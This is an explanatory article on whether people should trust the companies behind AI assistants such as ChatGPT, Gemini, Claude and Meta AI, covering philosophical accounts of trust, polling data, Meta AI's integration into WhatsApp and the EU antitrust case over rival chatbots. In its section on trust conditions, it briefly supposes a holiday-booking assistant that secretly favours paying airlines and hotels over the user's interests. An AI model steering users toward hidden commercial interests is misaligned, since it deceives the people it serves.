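# Trust in the companies that make widely used AI assistants

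## What does it mean to trust the company behind an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose AI product that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. People use them to plan meals, draft letters, write software and make sense of a doctor's report. Newer versions also act on a user's behalf, such as by searching shops or planning a trip. Very few users can find out how a company trained and tested its assistant or what it changed recently, so relying on the assistant also means relying on the company.

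The company behind an AI assistant can be its developer, its deployer or both. The developer trains the model, the software that learns from huge amounts of text and produces the answers. The deployer offers the assistant to users. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, as do Google for Gemini, Anthropic for Claude and Meta for Meta AI. But a bank can also pay to use a developer's model and offer it under the bank's name. The customer then deals with a deployer that may have no access to the underlying model.

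The user numbers are very large, though they measure different things. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all in September 2026. In October, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The figure for Meta AI is older. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said more than a billion people used it each month. In the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he said daily users had grown 60% since a rebuild that spring, but gave no new total. It is also hard to say who counts as a user, because Meta builds the assistant into features of its other apps. eNCA's news report on the billion figure, *Meta AI bot used a billion times monthly*, left open how many of these people had sought out the chatbot and how many had just come across it. By comparison,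 Muse, a separate Meta agent that people have to sign up for, had more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada two months after its August launch, according to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*.

A company that both develops and deploys an assistant can change it for all its users at once. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced a new model on April 8, 2026, and Meta began using it in the Meta AI app and website the same day. Three weeks later, finance chief Susan Li told investors in Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that the model was also answering direct chats with Meta AI across the company's apps. The switch was not careless, since Meta had spent nine months on the rebuild and had worked with physicians on the health answers. Still, a WhatsApp user who had spent a year learning Meta AI's strengths and weaknesses had learned those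 of a different model. By July, Meta was also selling access to its models through a public programming interface, which makes it a developer for other companies' products too.

### Reliance, trust and confidence

People use "trust" for several attitudes that philosophers distinguish. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) distinguish these attitudes as they apply to AI assistants. All six authors worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, so they were writing about when the public should trust developers like their own employer. This is relevant when they count unwarranted distrust among the harms.

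Reliance is acting on the prediction that something will behave as it has before, as a commuter relies on the 8:15 train without thinking about motives. Trust also involves accepting vulnerability to someone because one expects them to be competent and either to have good motives or to keep their commitments. A commuter is annoyed when the train doesn't come, but may feel betrayed when a friend who promised a lift doesn't come.

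Philosophers disagree about what that extra element is. Some say that trusting someone means counting on their goodwill. Others say it is enough to count on them to do what they have committed to do. The second account is much easier to apply to companies. It is hard to say what a corporation with tens of thousands of employees feels towards a user, but it does make promises, and outsiders can sometimes check whether it keeps them.

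Trustworthiness means deserving trust for a given task, whether or not anyone gives it. People sometimes trust swindlers and suspect honest strangers, so an opinion poll can measure trust but not trustworthiness. Both also depend on the task; a person may, for example, trust a neighbour with the house keys but not with the tax return.

A user can have excellent evidence that a company is trustworthy and still be wrong, because the evidence was misleading. Manzini and colleagues grant that what ultimately matters is whether the company deserves trust, but they base their account of "justified trust" on what it is reasonable to believe given the available evidence, since that is all a user has. They also use "justified" in a permissive sense. Good evidence gives a person a reason to trust and makes trusting reasonable, but holding back is not a mistake, so on this reading no amount of good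 conduct entitles a company to its users' trust.

Confidence is reliance backed by outside rules, checks and penalties. A patient in an unfamiliar hospital knows nothing about the surgeon's character, but can count on the fact that the surgeon has passed exams and could lose a licence, and that a court would hear a complaint. The philosophers whom Manzini and colleagues follow here conclude that when people cannot form beliefs about the motives of those they deal with, and particularly when the other side may have competing interests, the relationship should rest on assurances and guarantees instead of trust.

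Nearly everyone who uses an AI assistant relies on people they do not know, who train it for a business with aims of its own. The more evidence users have about the company, the less they need to trust it, so a user who asks whether the company can be trusted should usually also ask how much trust using the assistant requires.

### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Some philosophers think it is a category error to talk of trusting an AI system. In *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis argue this with the example of a navigation app. A tourist driving in an unfamiliar city picks the fastest route the app offers and follows its spoken directions through a district notorious for car hijackings. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis think the tourist only relied on the app, though the tourist would call that trust.

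Stamatiou and Karakonstantis draw on two philosophers' accounts of trust. Richard Holton holds that trusting means treating the other as a person who can earn praise or blame, and being ready to feel betrayed. Katherine Hawley holds that it means expecting the other to honour a commitment. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis argue that an AI system cannot be obliged to act in a user's best interest, and the idea that it might betray someone seems absurd to them, so it fails even a weaker test of trust. When a hearing aid works poorly in a noisy room, people don't call it untrustworthy. They ask how well it works in which conditions, and Stamatiou and Karakonstantis want people to ask the same about each component of an AI assistant.

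People can develop a general feeling of trust in an AI assistant because it uses one simple voice for dozens of functions, from playing music to answering medical questions, and they can hardly tell which function they are relying on. Companies also design assistants to be sociable, and the assistants tend to state things flatly, without indicating how likely they are to be wrong.

One of several replies is that people who trust an assistant are really trusting those who designed, built or checked it. This seems right, and the navigation example supports it. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis report that an American couple who were attacked and robbed after following such directions are suing Google. The objection also doesn't rule out this reply, because its proponents explicitly set aside trust in organisations, which they say always leads back to human beings. Whether to trust OpenAI therefore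 remains an open question even if nobody can trust ChatGPT.

Manzini and colleagues report another reply, which appeals to experience. People who know they are talking to a machine still form something like a trusting relationship with it, and human-like behaviour can even make up for poor reliability. This is good evidence that people can get hurt in ways the word "reliance" does not capture, but it does not show that a machine can deserve trust.

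Manzini and colleagues add their own argument that the concept of trust does apply to AI systems. They argue that reliance presupposes regular behaviour, while AI systems are opaque and often irregular, and that uncertainty is a mark of trust. This is the weakest of the replies, because weather is uncertain too, and a farmer who plants before a storm has not trusted the weather. They partly concede the point in a note, where they attribute uncertainty between people to the chance of betrayal, and uncertainty about AI to its complexity and its surroundings.

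Purves, Sturm and Madock take a different approach in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, treating an AI system as part of the institution that runs it. They consider the system trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and comes with public evidence of both. This is a middle course between the two options they see in the earlier literature: either only full moral agents can be trustworthy, which makes "trustworthy AI" nonsense, or trustworthiness is just reliability, which even a good hammer has.

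Purves and colleagues restrict their account to AI that informs decisions about whether a person qualifies for good or bad treatment, such as a loan or early release from prison. They argue that only systems of this kind can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, so an assistant that drafts emails falls outside their account. They do not apply their three conditions to the company behind an assistant, but doing so is a short step, since they began from an account of trust in institutions, and a company is an institution. To be trustworthy, a developer would then have to be good at building assistants, respond properly when, say, a user turns out to be a child or in distress, and publish evidence on both counts.

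The two accounts differ on whether a company must publish evidence to be trustworthy. For Manzini and colleagues, evidence is how users find out whether a company is trustworthy, so a company could in principle deserve trust without publishing any. For Purves and colleagues, publishing the evidence is part of being trustworthy, so a competent and decent but secretive developer falls short. The difference matters in practice because developers do withhold information, sometimes for good reasons. For example, a full description of a dangerous test could help someone repeat it. On the first view, such secrecy makes a company harder to judge, while on the second it counts against the company itself, however good its reasons.

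### Two objects, two expectations and three levels of evidence

Manzini and colleagues build on these foundations by first distinguishing users' trust in an assistant from their trust in its developer, a term that includes researchers and states as well as corporations. They admit that this distinction is too simple, because one company may train a model that another turns into a product.

Users expect both competence and alignment from an assistant and its developer. Competence is the ability to do what users expect. Alignment with users is the fit between what the assistant and its developer pursue and what users value or need. To be trustworthy, an assistant must be capable of what it is supposed to do and fit its users' values and interests. The developer must have the competence to build a capable assistant, and the competence, motives and commitments to build one that fits its users.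 Only the developer needs motives and commitments, so on this account an assistant can be trustworthy without having good intentions.

Each condition can fail while the others hold:

- An assistant may lack competence in a field where the user cannot tell, such as managing money. Marketing makes this worse, and so does the tendency of conversational systems to produce believable nonsense.
- An assistant may be misaligned by accident. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant whose makers tuned it on an internet forum where laypeople swap health tips. It sounds persuasive and gives unsafe advice that its makers never wanted.
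- A developer may lack the competence to show that its product is safe. Manzini and colleagues think researchers neglect this kind of misplaced trust.
- A developer's aims may differ from the user's. In their example a user thinks of the assistant as a friend who books holidays to the user's taste, while by design it favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access.

The holiday case is the hardest to detect because the flights are real, the booking goes through, and nothing looks like an error. A user who judged the assistant by whether it worked would find no fault with it.

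People can also trust an AI assistant too little, or judge it by an outdated version. Someone who tried an early release may underestimate what an updated version can do, including the harm it can do. If distrust is concentrated among older people, or in communities that earlier technologies served badly, those groups could miss out on help with education or health. That is a fair worry, although a developer's staff have an obvious reason to raise it. Whether the distrust is a mistake depends on the company.

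To find out whether the conditions hold, Manzini and colleagues look for evidence in design, organisational practice and third-party governance. Design covers the developer's work on the product itself: research to make models safe and open to inspection, tests throughout development, and monitoring after release. They put special weight on studying people as they use an assistant, because most tests in 2024 examined the model alone. Such studies could show that an AI tutor's friendly manner helps a pupil stick with calculus without misleading the pupil about what the tutor is.

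Evidence about an assistant's design is limited for several reasons. Large models sometimes show abilities nobody predicted, and no developer can foresee everything people will ask for. Assistants working for different people may interfere with each other, as when two of them try to buy the same concert tickets. Developers also acquire intimate knowledge about their users, and testing the model doesn't show what the company will do with that knowledge.

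Organisational practices therefore matter. A developer can publish principles, set up internal review, adopt a framework for finding and reducing risks, and assign testing to a team that does not report to the people building the product. Manzini and colleagues recall the tobacco companies that misled smokers and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions, so they do not propose taking a company's word. They want claims precise enough to be proved false. For example, people could catch a company breaking the promise "We will test every new model for this ability before release and publish the result", whereas "We take safety seriously" is compatible with anything the company might do.

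Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that company practice has its own limits. Commercial goals put pressure on internal safeguards, and firms improvise because the field has few settled standards. A company can improve its reputation as soon as it signs up to a commitment, and often faces little penalty for ignoring it later. To address these limits, they add third-party governance, meaning laws, regulators, standards bodies, outside audits and ways for users to seek redress. The division between developer and deployer also creates what they call the problem of many hands. The developer controls the model but cannot anticipate every use of it, while the deployer chose the use but may be unable to look inside the model, so each can blame the other when something goes wrong.

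Manzini and colleagues hold that all three levels are necessary, and that even together the resulting documents are a signal of trustworthiness, not full proof. It counts in the paper's favour that Google employees concluded that a developer's own practices may not be enough. But they leave open how much testing is sufficient, so a company could do a little at every level and claim to have met the standard. They also leave open whose values an assistant should fit when a user wants something harmful. The scheme does not stress that the company itself produces most of the evidence at two of the levels, design and its own practices, so even a large amount of that evidence is still one interested party's account.

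### How much trust a task needs

A short calculation shows how sure a user has to be. Suppose someone is deciding whether to rely on an assistant for one task. If the company is trustworthy for that task, relying brings a benefit *B*. If it is not, relying brings an average loss *L*. Doing without the assistant brings neither. Write *p* for the probability that the company is trustworthy for the task. Relying is then worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That is above zero when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, and moving the terms with *p* to one side gives

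*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

A person might ask an AI assistant whether two medicines are safe together. A right answer saves a call to the pharmacist, but a wrong one may do real harm. If the loss is nine times the benefit, *p* must exceed 0.9. Nine is probably too low here, and if the loss is ninety-nine times the benefit, *p* must exceed 0.99. If the same person asks for wedding toast ideas, a bad suggestion wastes a minute. If that loss is a quarter of the benefit, *p* only has to exceed 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. Someone who thinks the company is probably untrustworthy can therefore still sensibly ask its assistant for toast ideas.

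So a person can, without contradiction, use an assistant every day and refuse to rely on it for information about medicines. A single verdict on whether a company is trustworthy is of little use to anyone making a decision.

The bar also depends on the alternatives. If the pharmacist would give half the benefit at no risk, the assistant has to beat that, and in the nine-to-one case *p* must exceed 0.95. Checking can lower the bar. If reading the leaflet in the box takes effort worth a tenth of *B* and catches enough mistakes to cut the loss from nine times *B* to *B*, the bar falls from 0.9 to 0.55. Confidence depends on the same quantities. A court that awards compensation lowers *L*, and a penalty that keeps a company honest raises *p*, though in both cases the user learns nothing about the company's motives.

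No user knows *p*, and past experience helps less than it seems to. A developer that replaces its model may change *p* on a date the user did not choose and may not notice. Users can also collect the most evidence for themselves where the bar is lowest. A person can try a hundred toasts and see at a glance which were bad, but will ask about dangerous combinations of medicines only a few times in a life, and may never learn that an answer was wrong. For questions like that, where the bar is highest, users depend almost entirely on what the company, or somebody watching the company, can show them.

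## Do people trust AI companies, and what does that show?

In November 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked American adults how much confidence they had in various groups to act in the public's best interests. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33% had confidence in technology company leaders, a lower share than for any other group in the survey.

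In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 8% had a great deal or quite a bit, 25% had some, and 59% had not too much or none. The share with confidence is therefore 8% or 33%, depending on whether "some" counts. The answers were almost the same in August 2024. Gallup asks about businesses in general, including any bank or shop that uses AI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among people aged 18 to 29, the figure fell from 30% to 20%.

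Young adults also had little trust in individual executives. In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine tech leaders to act responsibly on AI. Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust*, gives the sample size as 1,088. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI at 31%, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta at 29%, Sundar Pichai of Google at 26% and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 24%. Alex Karp of the data firm Palantir was the least trusted, at 19%. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports some of the "don't trust" shares, including 69% for Altman and 81% for Karp. Each matching pair of "trust" and "don't trust" shares adds up to exactly 100%, so respondents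 apparently had no "don't know" option.

Whether a poll offers a "don't know" option matters a lot for less famous names. Morning Consult, a firm that sells brand tracking, offers one when it asks whether people trust a brand to do the right thing. In March and April 2026, 73% of US adults gave no opinion of Anthropic, 17% trusted it and 9% distrusted it, according to *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026). Yet about 76% of the young adults in the CNBC poll said they didn't trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Age explains some of the difference, because Gen Z trusted AI brands less than any other group in Morning Consult's data. The CNBC question was also about a person rather than a brand. But many of those young adults had probably never formed a view of Amodei, and people naturally say they don't trust someone they don't know.

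Checklists have a similar problem, because people who don't tick a statement of trust don't necessarily distrust the companies. Laughlin reports that 12% of Americans agreed that the leaders of US AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, while 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run these companies. At least 60% therefore ticked neither statement.

Most people in Britain have negative opinions of AI firms but think far worse of tobacco and gambling firms, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* (autumn 2026). Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five are not fans of the AI giants. AI ranks lower in the US, where it has the tenth-highest distrust of the 198 product categories that Morning Consult tracks, just ahead of social media.

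### Why people use what they distrust

Use of AI chatbots has grown while confidence in the companies has stayed flat. In Pew's February survey, 49% of adults said they used chatbots, whereas in August 2024 only 33% had ever tried one. About half of adults don't use chatbots, and they could account for most of the distrust, but not all of it. 33% of adults have at least some confidence in the companies, so even if all of them use chatbots, another 16% of adults use chatbots without having even some confidence. That is about a third of users, and the true share is probably higher.

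One explanation is that people trust the product without trusting the firm. In November 2025, NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 adults how much they trusted the information AI provides. The *AI Adoption Report* (NORC, 2026) found that half had some or a lot of trust, well above the share with confidence in the companies. The figure was 80% among people who used AI daily in their personal lives and 20% among those who never did. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other. The figures fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that people who distrust AI avoid it, and 45% of the non-users in Pew's survey named doubts about accuracy as a major reason.

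In Morning Consult's US data, ChatGPT's net trust (the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) was +18, while OpenAI's was about +9. Part of that gap may be because fewer people know the company's name, since 44% had no opinion of OpenAI. A similar gap may exist in Britain. In June 2026, YouGov found that ChatGPT was better regarded there than the average AI brand on almost every measure, despite public disputes over OpenAI's structure and its effect on privacy.

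People also seem to doubt the companies' motives more than their competence. In Morning Consult's checklist, 24% agreed that AI companies' products help people do their jobs more effectively, while 13% agreed that the companies are sincerely interested in limiting harm. Common Dreams (2026) similarly quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Americans always suspect Big Tech of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". People with that suspicion can still find the products useful. Among chatbot users surveyed by Pew, 61% said chatbots helped their productivity and 58% said chatbots helped them stay informed.

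A lack of alternatives explains less about chatbot use, because half of US adults don't use a chatbot. It matters more for AI answers that search engines show without being asked. In the six countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 54% of people had seen such an answer in the past week. The figure was 70% in Argentina but only 29% in France, where Google had not yet introduced its version. The number of people who "used" AI in this sense therefore depended heavily on a decision by Google. People who distrust all chatbot makers about equally also have little reason to switch chatbots.

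Low stakes are a better explanation, because many requests, like the one for wedding toast ideas, need little trust. Searching for information was the most common use in Pew's survey, at 86% of users, and half used chatbots for fun. But 42% of users, or one US adult in five, asked for medical advice. The Reuters Institute found that many people limit the risk by checking AI answers on health and politics against traditional sources. In December 2025, 68% of Americans told YouGov they would not let AI act without specific approval.

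It is hard to say how far this caution goes in practice. Only a third of people in the Reuters Institute's survey said they consistently clicked through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Pew asked whether people sought medical advice from chatbots, but its results don't show how many acted on that advice without asking anyone else, and those are the people misplaced trust would harm most.

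### Why a poll cannot settle whether trust is deserved

In *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), YouGov asked Americans on November 13 to rate the trustworthiness of the leaders of major AI companies. Although the question was about trustworthiness, the answers measure only how much respondents trust the leaders, since most cannot observe how the leaders behave.

A poll is evidence about a company only if people's answers depend on how the company behaves. Morning Consult's international figures suggest that much of the answer depends on other things. ChatGPT's net trust was +80 in Nigeria, +73 in India, +21 in Japan, +11 in the UK and +3 in Canada, although the same company makes it in all five countries. ChatGPT may work better in some languages than in others, and people in some places give pollsters more favorable answers about everything, but neither seems likely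 to make OpenAI deserve that much more trust in Nigeria than in Canada.

Distrust of tech leaders also predates AI assistants. Three years before ChatGPT came out, Pew Research Center (2019) found that 55% of US adults thought tech leaders admitted mistakes and took responsibility for them only a little of the time or never. An AI company founded since then would probably have met with suspicion however well it behaved.

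High trust doesn't show that AI companies deserve it, either. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) describes a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI. A third of managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of employees. Managers may know something their staff don't, use AI for tasks it does better, or see fewer of its mistakes. Trust also differs by income. Americans earning over $100,000 gave AI companies a net score of +11 for using AI responsibly, while those earning under $50,000 gave them −22. Both groups could be right about their own situation if the richer group benefits more from AI and recovers more easily from its errors.

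Public opinion still provides some evidence of whether AI companies deserve trust, because users are good judges of the failures they can see, and they learn about others from the news. Average net trust in ten leading AI brands fell from about 12 in October 2025 to 8.5 in April 2026. Laughlin notes that the fall coincided with reports of AI-related layoffs, deepfakes, and mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots. If those reports drove the fall, people were responding to evidence, but an average over ten brands can't show which company deserved to lose trust.

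Polls are more informative about what people want done. In the CNBC poll, 40% of young adults said the federal government must set the rules for AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and only 8% wanted no regulation. Most therefore wanted a basis for confidence that does not depend on the companies' motives. But they may not expect the government to provide it. In Pew's February survey, only 25% of adults had at least some confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 33% for the companies themselves.

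### Cues that carry information and cues that do not

People who can't inspect a company judge it by cues, which are things they can easily observe and take as signs of trustworthiness. One cue is fluency. A clear, well-organised answer from a human writer is some evidence that the writer knows the subject, but an AI assistant can be equally fluent when it is wrong. Another cue is friendliness, but a developer can adjust an assistant's tone without changing how it treats users.

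Surveys suggest that people judge AI assistants partly by the company's other products. Meta AI was the only AI brand on which a majority of Americans who don't use AI had an opinion, and Laughlin thinks this is because they know Facebook and Meta. In Japan, Google Search is the most trusted of all the brands Morning Consult tracks, which Laughlin believes has helped Gemini rise there. A good record in search is relevant to whether Google can build a competent assistant, but it is much weaker evidence about how Gemini handles a user in distress.

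A cue is warranted if it really does go together with the quality people infer from it. How much it should change someone's mind depends on how much likelier a trustworthy company is to show it than an untrustworthy one:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × P(cue | trustworthy) / P(cue | untrustworthy)

Suppose a user thinks the odds that a company is trustworthy are even. If nearly every company makes its assistant friendly, the ratio is about 1 and friendliness should not change those odds. Now suppose that 60% of trustworthy companies would let outsiders test their assistant and publish all the results, but only 10% of untrustworthy ones would. The ratio is 6, so the odds rise to 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. That is still below the 0.9 needed in the question about two medicines, when the possible loss was nine times the benefit. A second, independent cue of the same strength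 would raise the probability to 0.97. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones precisely, but this is the right comparison to make.

Cues are most likely to be warranted when they cost an untrustworthy company more than a trustworthy one. A television campaign doesn't meet this condition, because a careless company can buy one as easily as a careful company can. A legally enforceable promise to pay $10,000 to anyone a developer's assistant seriously harms could meet it. If a careful company's assistant causes such harm once in a million conversations, the promise costs the company one cent per conversation. If a careless company's assistant does so once in ten thousand, the promise costs a dollar per conversation. When the extra trust is worth ten cents per conversation, the careful company gains by making the promise and the careless one loses. The promise works as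 a cue only if victims can prove the harm and get paid. Otherwise it costs both companies almost nothing, and both will make it.

Anyone can print a certification seal, so a label is informative only if the certifier can examine the product, rejects bad companies and acts against fakes. Users must also be able to tell such a label from an empty one. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning users to see the same assistant with a label from a demanding certifier, an invented label or no label. If the invented label raised trust as much as the demanding certifier's, users would be responding to the look of the seal, and a careless company could get the same benefit by designing its own.

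## What changes when an assistant is built into an app people already use?

People who install ChatGPT have chosen to try an AI assistant, but WhatsApp users in Europe had one added to an app they already used. Meta began adding Meta AI to WhatsApp there in March 2025, and it appeared as a glowing circle in the corner of the screen. Webwise's *Explained*, an Irish internet-safety guide, noted that users could not hide or disable it. They still couldn't in late November 2026, when Medina (2026), in *Cómo quitar Meta AI de WhatsApp*, could only explain how to delete chats with the assistant and the information users had given it.

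Meta launched the assistant in the US in 2023 but paused the European launch after Ireland's data protection regulator intervened over privacy. Users had less control than the regulator, because they could not switch the assistant off on their own phones.

### Consent by default

The design makes it easy to start using Meta AI without really choosing to. The search bar at the top of the screen leads to the assistant as well as to old messages, so a person looking for a message types into the same box as a person with a question for Meta AI. Users can also add the assistant to an existing group chat, which the other members may have joined years earlier. A reasonable defence of the feature is that nobody has to tap the Meta AI circle, and that it is handy to look up a recipe or the weather without leaving the app.

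People could object to Meta using their public Facebook and Instagram data to train its models, but they had to find a form in each app's privacy settings. An arrangement like this counts anyone who doesn't object as agreeing, whether they are content, busy or unaware that the form exists.

Defaults also make it harder to learn what people want. If the assistant were off by default, the share of users who turned it on would be a fair measure of demand, but no such measure exists because nobody can turn it off.

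### Reach before testing

A stand-alone assistant usually gains users gradually, and the first ones are often enthusiasts who expect mistakes. WhatsApp already has more than 2 billion users, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). Meta introduced Meta AI to Europe in stages, and it releases some new features first to people who run a trial version of the app. But a new model that Meta announced in April 2026 was answering direct chats across the company's apps within about three weeks.

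This matters because even a large trial can miss a rare fault. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 test conversations and none of them leads to serious harm. If the true rate of harm is *r*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* conversations is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*)

That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the clean trial rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3 in 100,000. If users then have 100 million conversations a week with the assistant, a rate just below that limit would mean almost 3,000 serious harms a week. These numbers are invented, and the true rate could be far lower, but the developer could not tell from the trial whether it was. It would have to find out by monitoring the assistant after release, when the people bearing the risk are users who never volunteered for a test.

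### What Meta AI can and cannot read

WhatsApp protects personal chats with end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in a chat can read the messages, and WhatsApp itself cannot. Meta AI does not change this for ordinary chats. According to Webwise, a notice at the start of a chat with the assistant says that it has access only to messages people share with it directly, not to their private messages with others.

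Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message on its way to the recipient, but when a user messages the assistant, the recipient is Meta's own system. The notice also advises users not to share sensitive information, since the assistant may keep it and use it to improve its answers.

WhatsApp chats with Meta AI look increasingly like chats with people. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026) describes a trial version that puts separate Meta AI conversations in the chat list and lets users give each one a name and a profile photo. A chat that Meta can read may therefore appear between chats with a sister and a football team, which Meta cannot read. The familiar look of a WhatsApp chat is a good sign of privacy when the other party is a person, but a poor one when it is Meta AI.

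WhatsApp's years of reliable messaging, like Google's record in search, are some evidence of engineering skill, but little evidence of what Meta does with a question someone asks its assistant about debt. *As WhatsApp Evolves — Now With Ads — So Should the Rules* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) urges regulators to treat WhatsApp as a bundle of features, only some of which are private messaging. Users would do well to think of it the same way. Even for encrypted chats, WhatsApp collects metadata, such as information about users' behaviour, which its privacy policy lets it share with Meta for advertising.

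### A private mode without records

On 13 May 2026, Meta launched Incognito Chat, a private mode for Meta AI. PPC Land reports that it uses trusted execution environments, sealed-off areas of a processor, to prevent even Meta from reading the conversation. The chats disappear when they end, and Meta says it does not store them on its servers. Digital Watch's *WhatsApp introduces private AI chat mode for Meta AI conversations* adds that the mode handled only text at first and that Meta promised safeguards to block harmful or illegal requests. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said people had asked for a more private way to discuss sensitive topics.

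This is better than a notice that tells people to keep sensitive matters to themselves. The claim is also precise enough that security experts could test it if Meta gave them enough access. But Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, raised the concern that disappearing conversations could make it harder to investigate harmful ones and hold anyone accountable.

Suppose a man asks the assistant how to come off a medicine, follows its advice and ends up in hospital. An ordinary chat may leave a record that his family, a court or Meta's engineers can examine. With Incognito Chat, it may be impossible to establish whether the assistant gave dangerous advice or he misread good advice. Confidence in a company depends partly on whether it can be penalised for harm, which requires proof. Outsiders also can't count how often the promised safeguards fail, and Meta loses some of the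 monitoring that could reveal faults too rare to show up in a trial.

There are also strong reasons to delete the records. A log can leak, and someone who asks about violence at home may be in danger if a partner finds the log. Phone conversations usually leave no transcript either, and few people object. But a faulty assistant can give the same bad answer to thousands of people, while a friend with a mistaken idea about medicines misleads only a few, so missing records matter more for assistants than for phone calls.

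As a compromise, Meta could let users keep an encrypted copy of the chat on their own phones and decide whether to show it to anyone. Meta still couldn't read it, but an injured user would have evidence. This would not help if the user had declined to keep a copy, or had died and left a locked phone.

### Shutting rival assistants out

Until mid-January 2026, WhatsApp users who disliked Meta AI could message a different assistant without leaving the app. Companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity connected their assistants through the WhatsApp Business API, which lets businesses link their own systems to WhatsApp. Users could then chat with an assistant much as they would with an airline or a shop.

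On 15 October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to bar AI companies from using the interface if AI was their main product, "as determined by Meta in its sole discretion", according to the terms quoted in The American Bazaar. A bank could still use an AI system to answer its customers. The ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to assistants already on WhatsApp. This left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant there.

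Competition authorities responded quickly. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation on 4 December 2025, and Italy's authority imposed temporary measures the same month. Brazil's authority followed in January. In February, the Commission sent Meta a statement of objections, which sets out preliminary charges and lets the company reply. The Commission believed that Meta probably dominated the European market for consumer messaging apps and was probably abusing that position (European Commission, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*, 2026).

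Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp on 4 March, for a fee. eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe* cites a TechCrunch report that Meta would charge between €0.0490 and €0.1323 for each reply, depending on the country. At those rates, a user who received ten replies a day would cost the provider roughly €15 to €40 a month, before the cost of running the AI. Few companies could afford that for a free assistant. In April, the European Commission called the fee "in effect equivalent" to the ban in *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* (2026). In May, Meta offered rivals one month of free access, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (2026).

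The Commission decided that was not enough and, on 9 June 2026, ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 2025. If Meta disobeys, it could face fines of up to 10% of annual turnover and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order is temporary and based on how the case looks "at first sight", so the Commission has not yet decided that Meta broke the law. It lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029 at the latest, according to Ribera's *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of EU competition policy, said that without the order the market might tip before the Commission had finished its work.

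### Meta's defence and the Commission's answers

In a statement quoted in ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), Meta complained that the order would give OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies a paid product for free, at the expense of the many European businesses that pay for it. Ribera answered that the fee was too high for rivals to sustain, so access remained blocked for everyone but Meta.

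Meta's prices made the complaint weak at the time. Businesses paid to send some messages, such as marketing, but since November 2024 they had paid nothing for ordinary replies to users, which are most of what an assistant sends. The March 2026 version of Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) confirms that AI companies would pay for such replies while other businesses would still send them free.

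The complaint became stronger on 1 October 2026, when Meta began charging all other businesses for these replies too (Meta, 2026). A bakery in Lyon may now pay for each answer it sends a customer, while OpenAI can answer users in France for free. This difference is awkward for the Commission, even though Meta created it by raising its prices while the order was in force. A moderate fee for every business would be easier to defend than the fee Meta set only for AI companies.

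Meta also argued that rival chatbots strained its systems. Out-Law's *Messaging platform faces EU antitrust scrutiny over AI restrictions* (2025) quotes a WhatsApp spokesperson as saying the systems "were not designed to support" that load. Ribera replied that the Commission was only asking Meta to return to what it had done until January. Meta's decision to readmit rivals for a fee also suggests that its systems could handle at least some of the traffic, although a high fee would have limited the volume.

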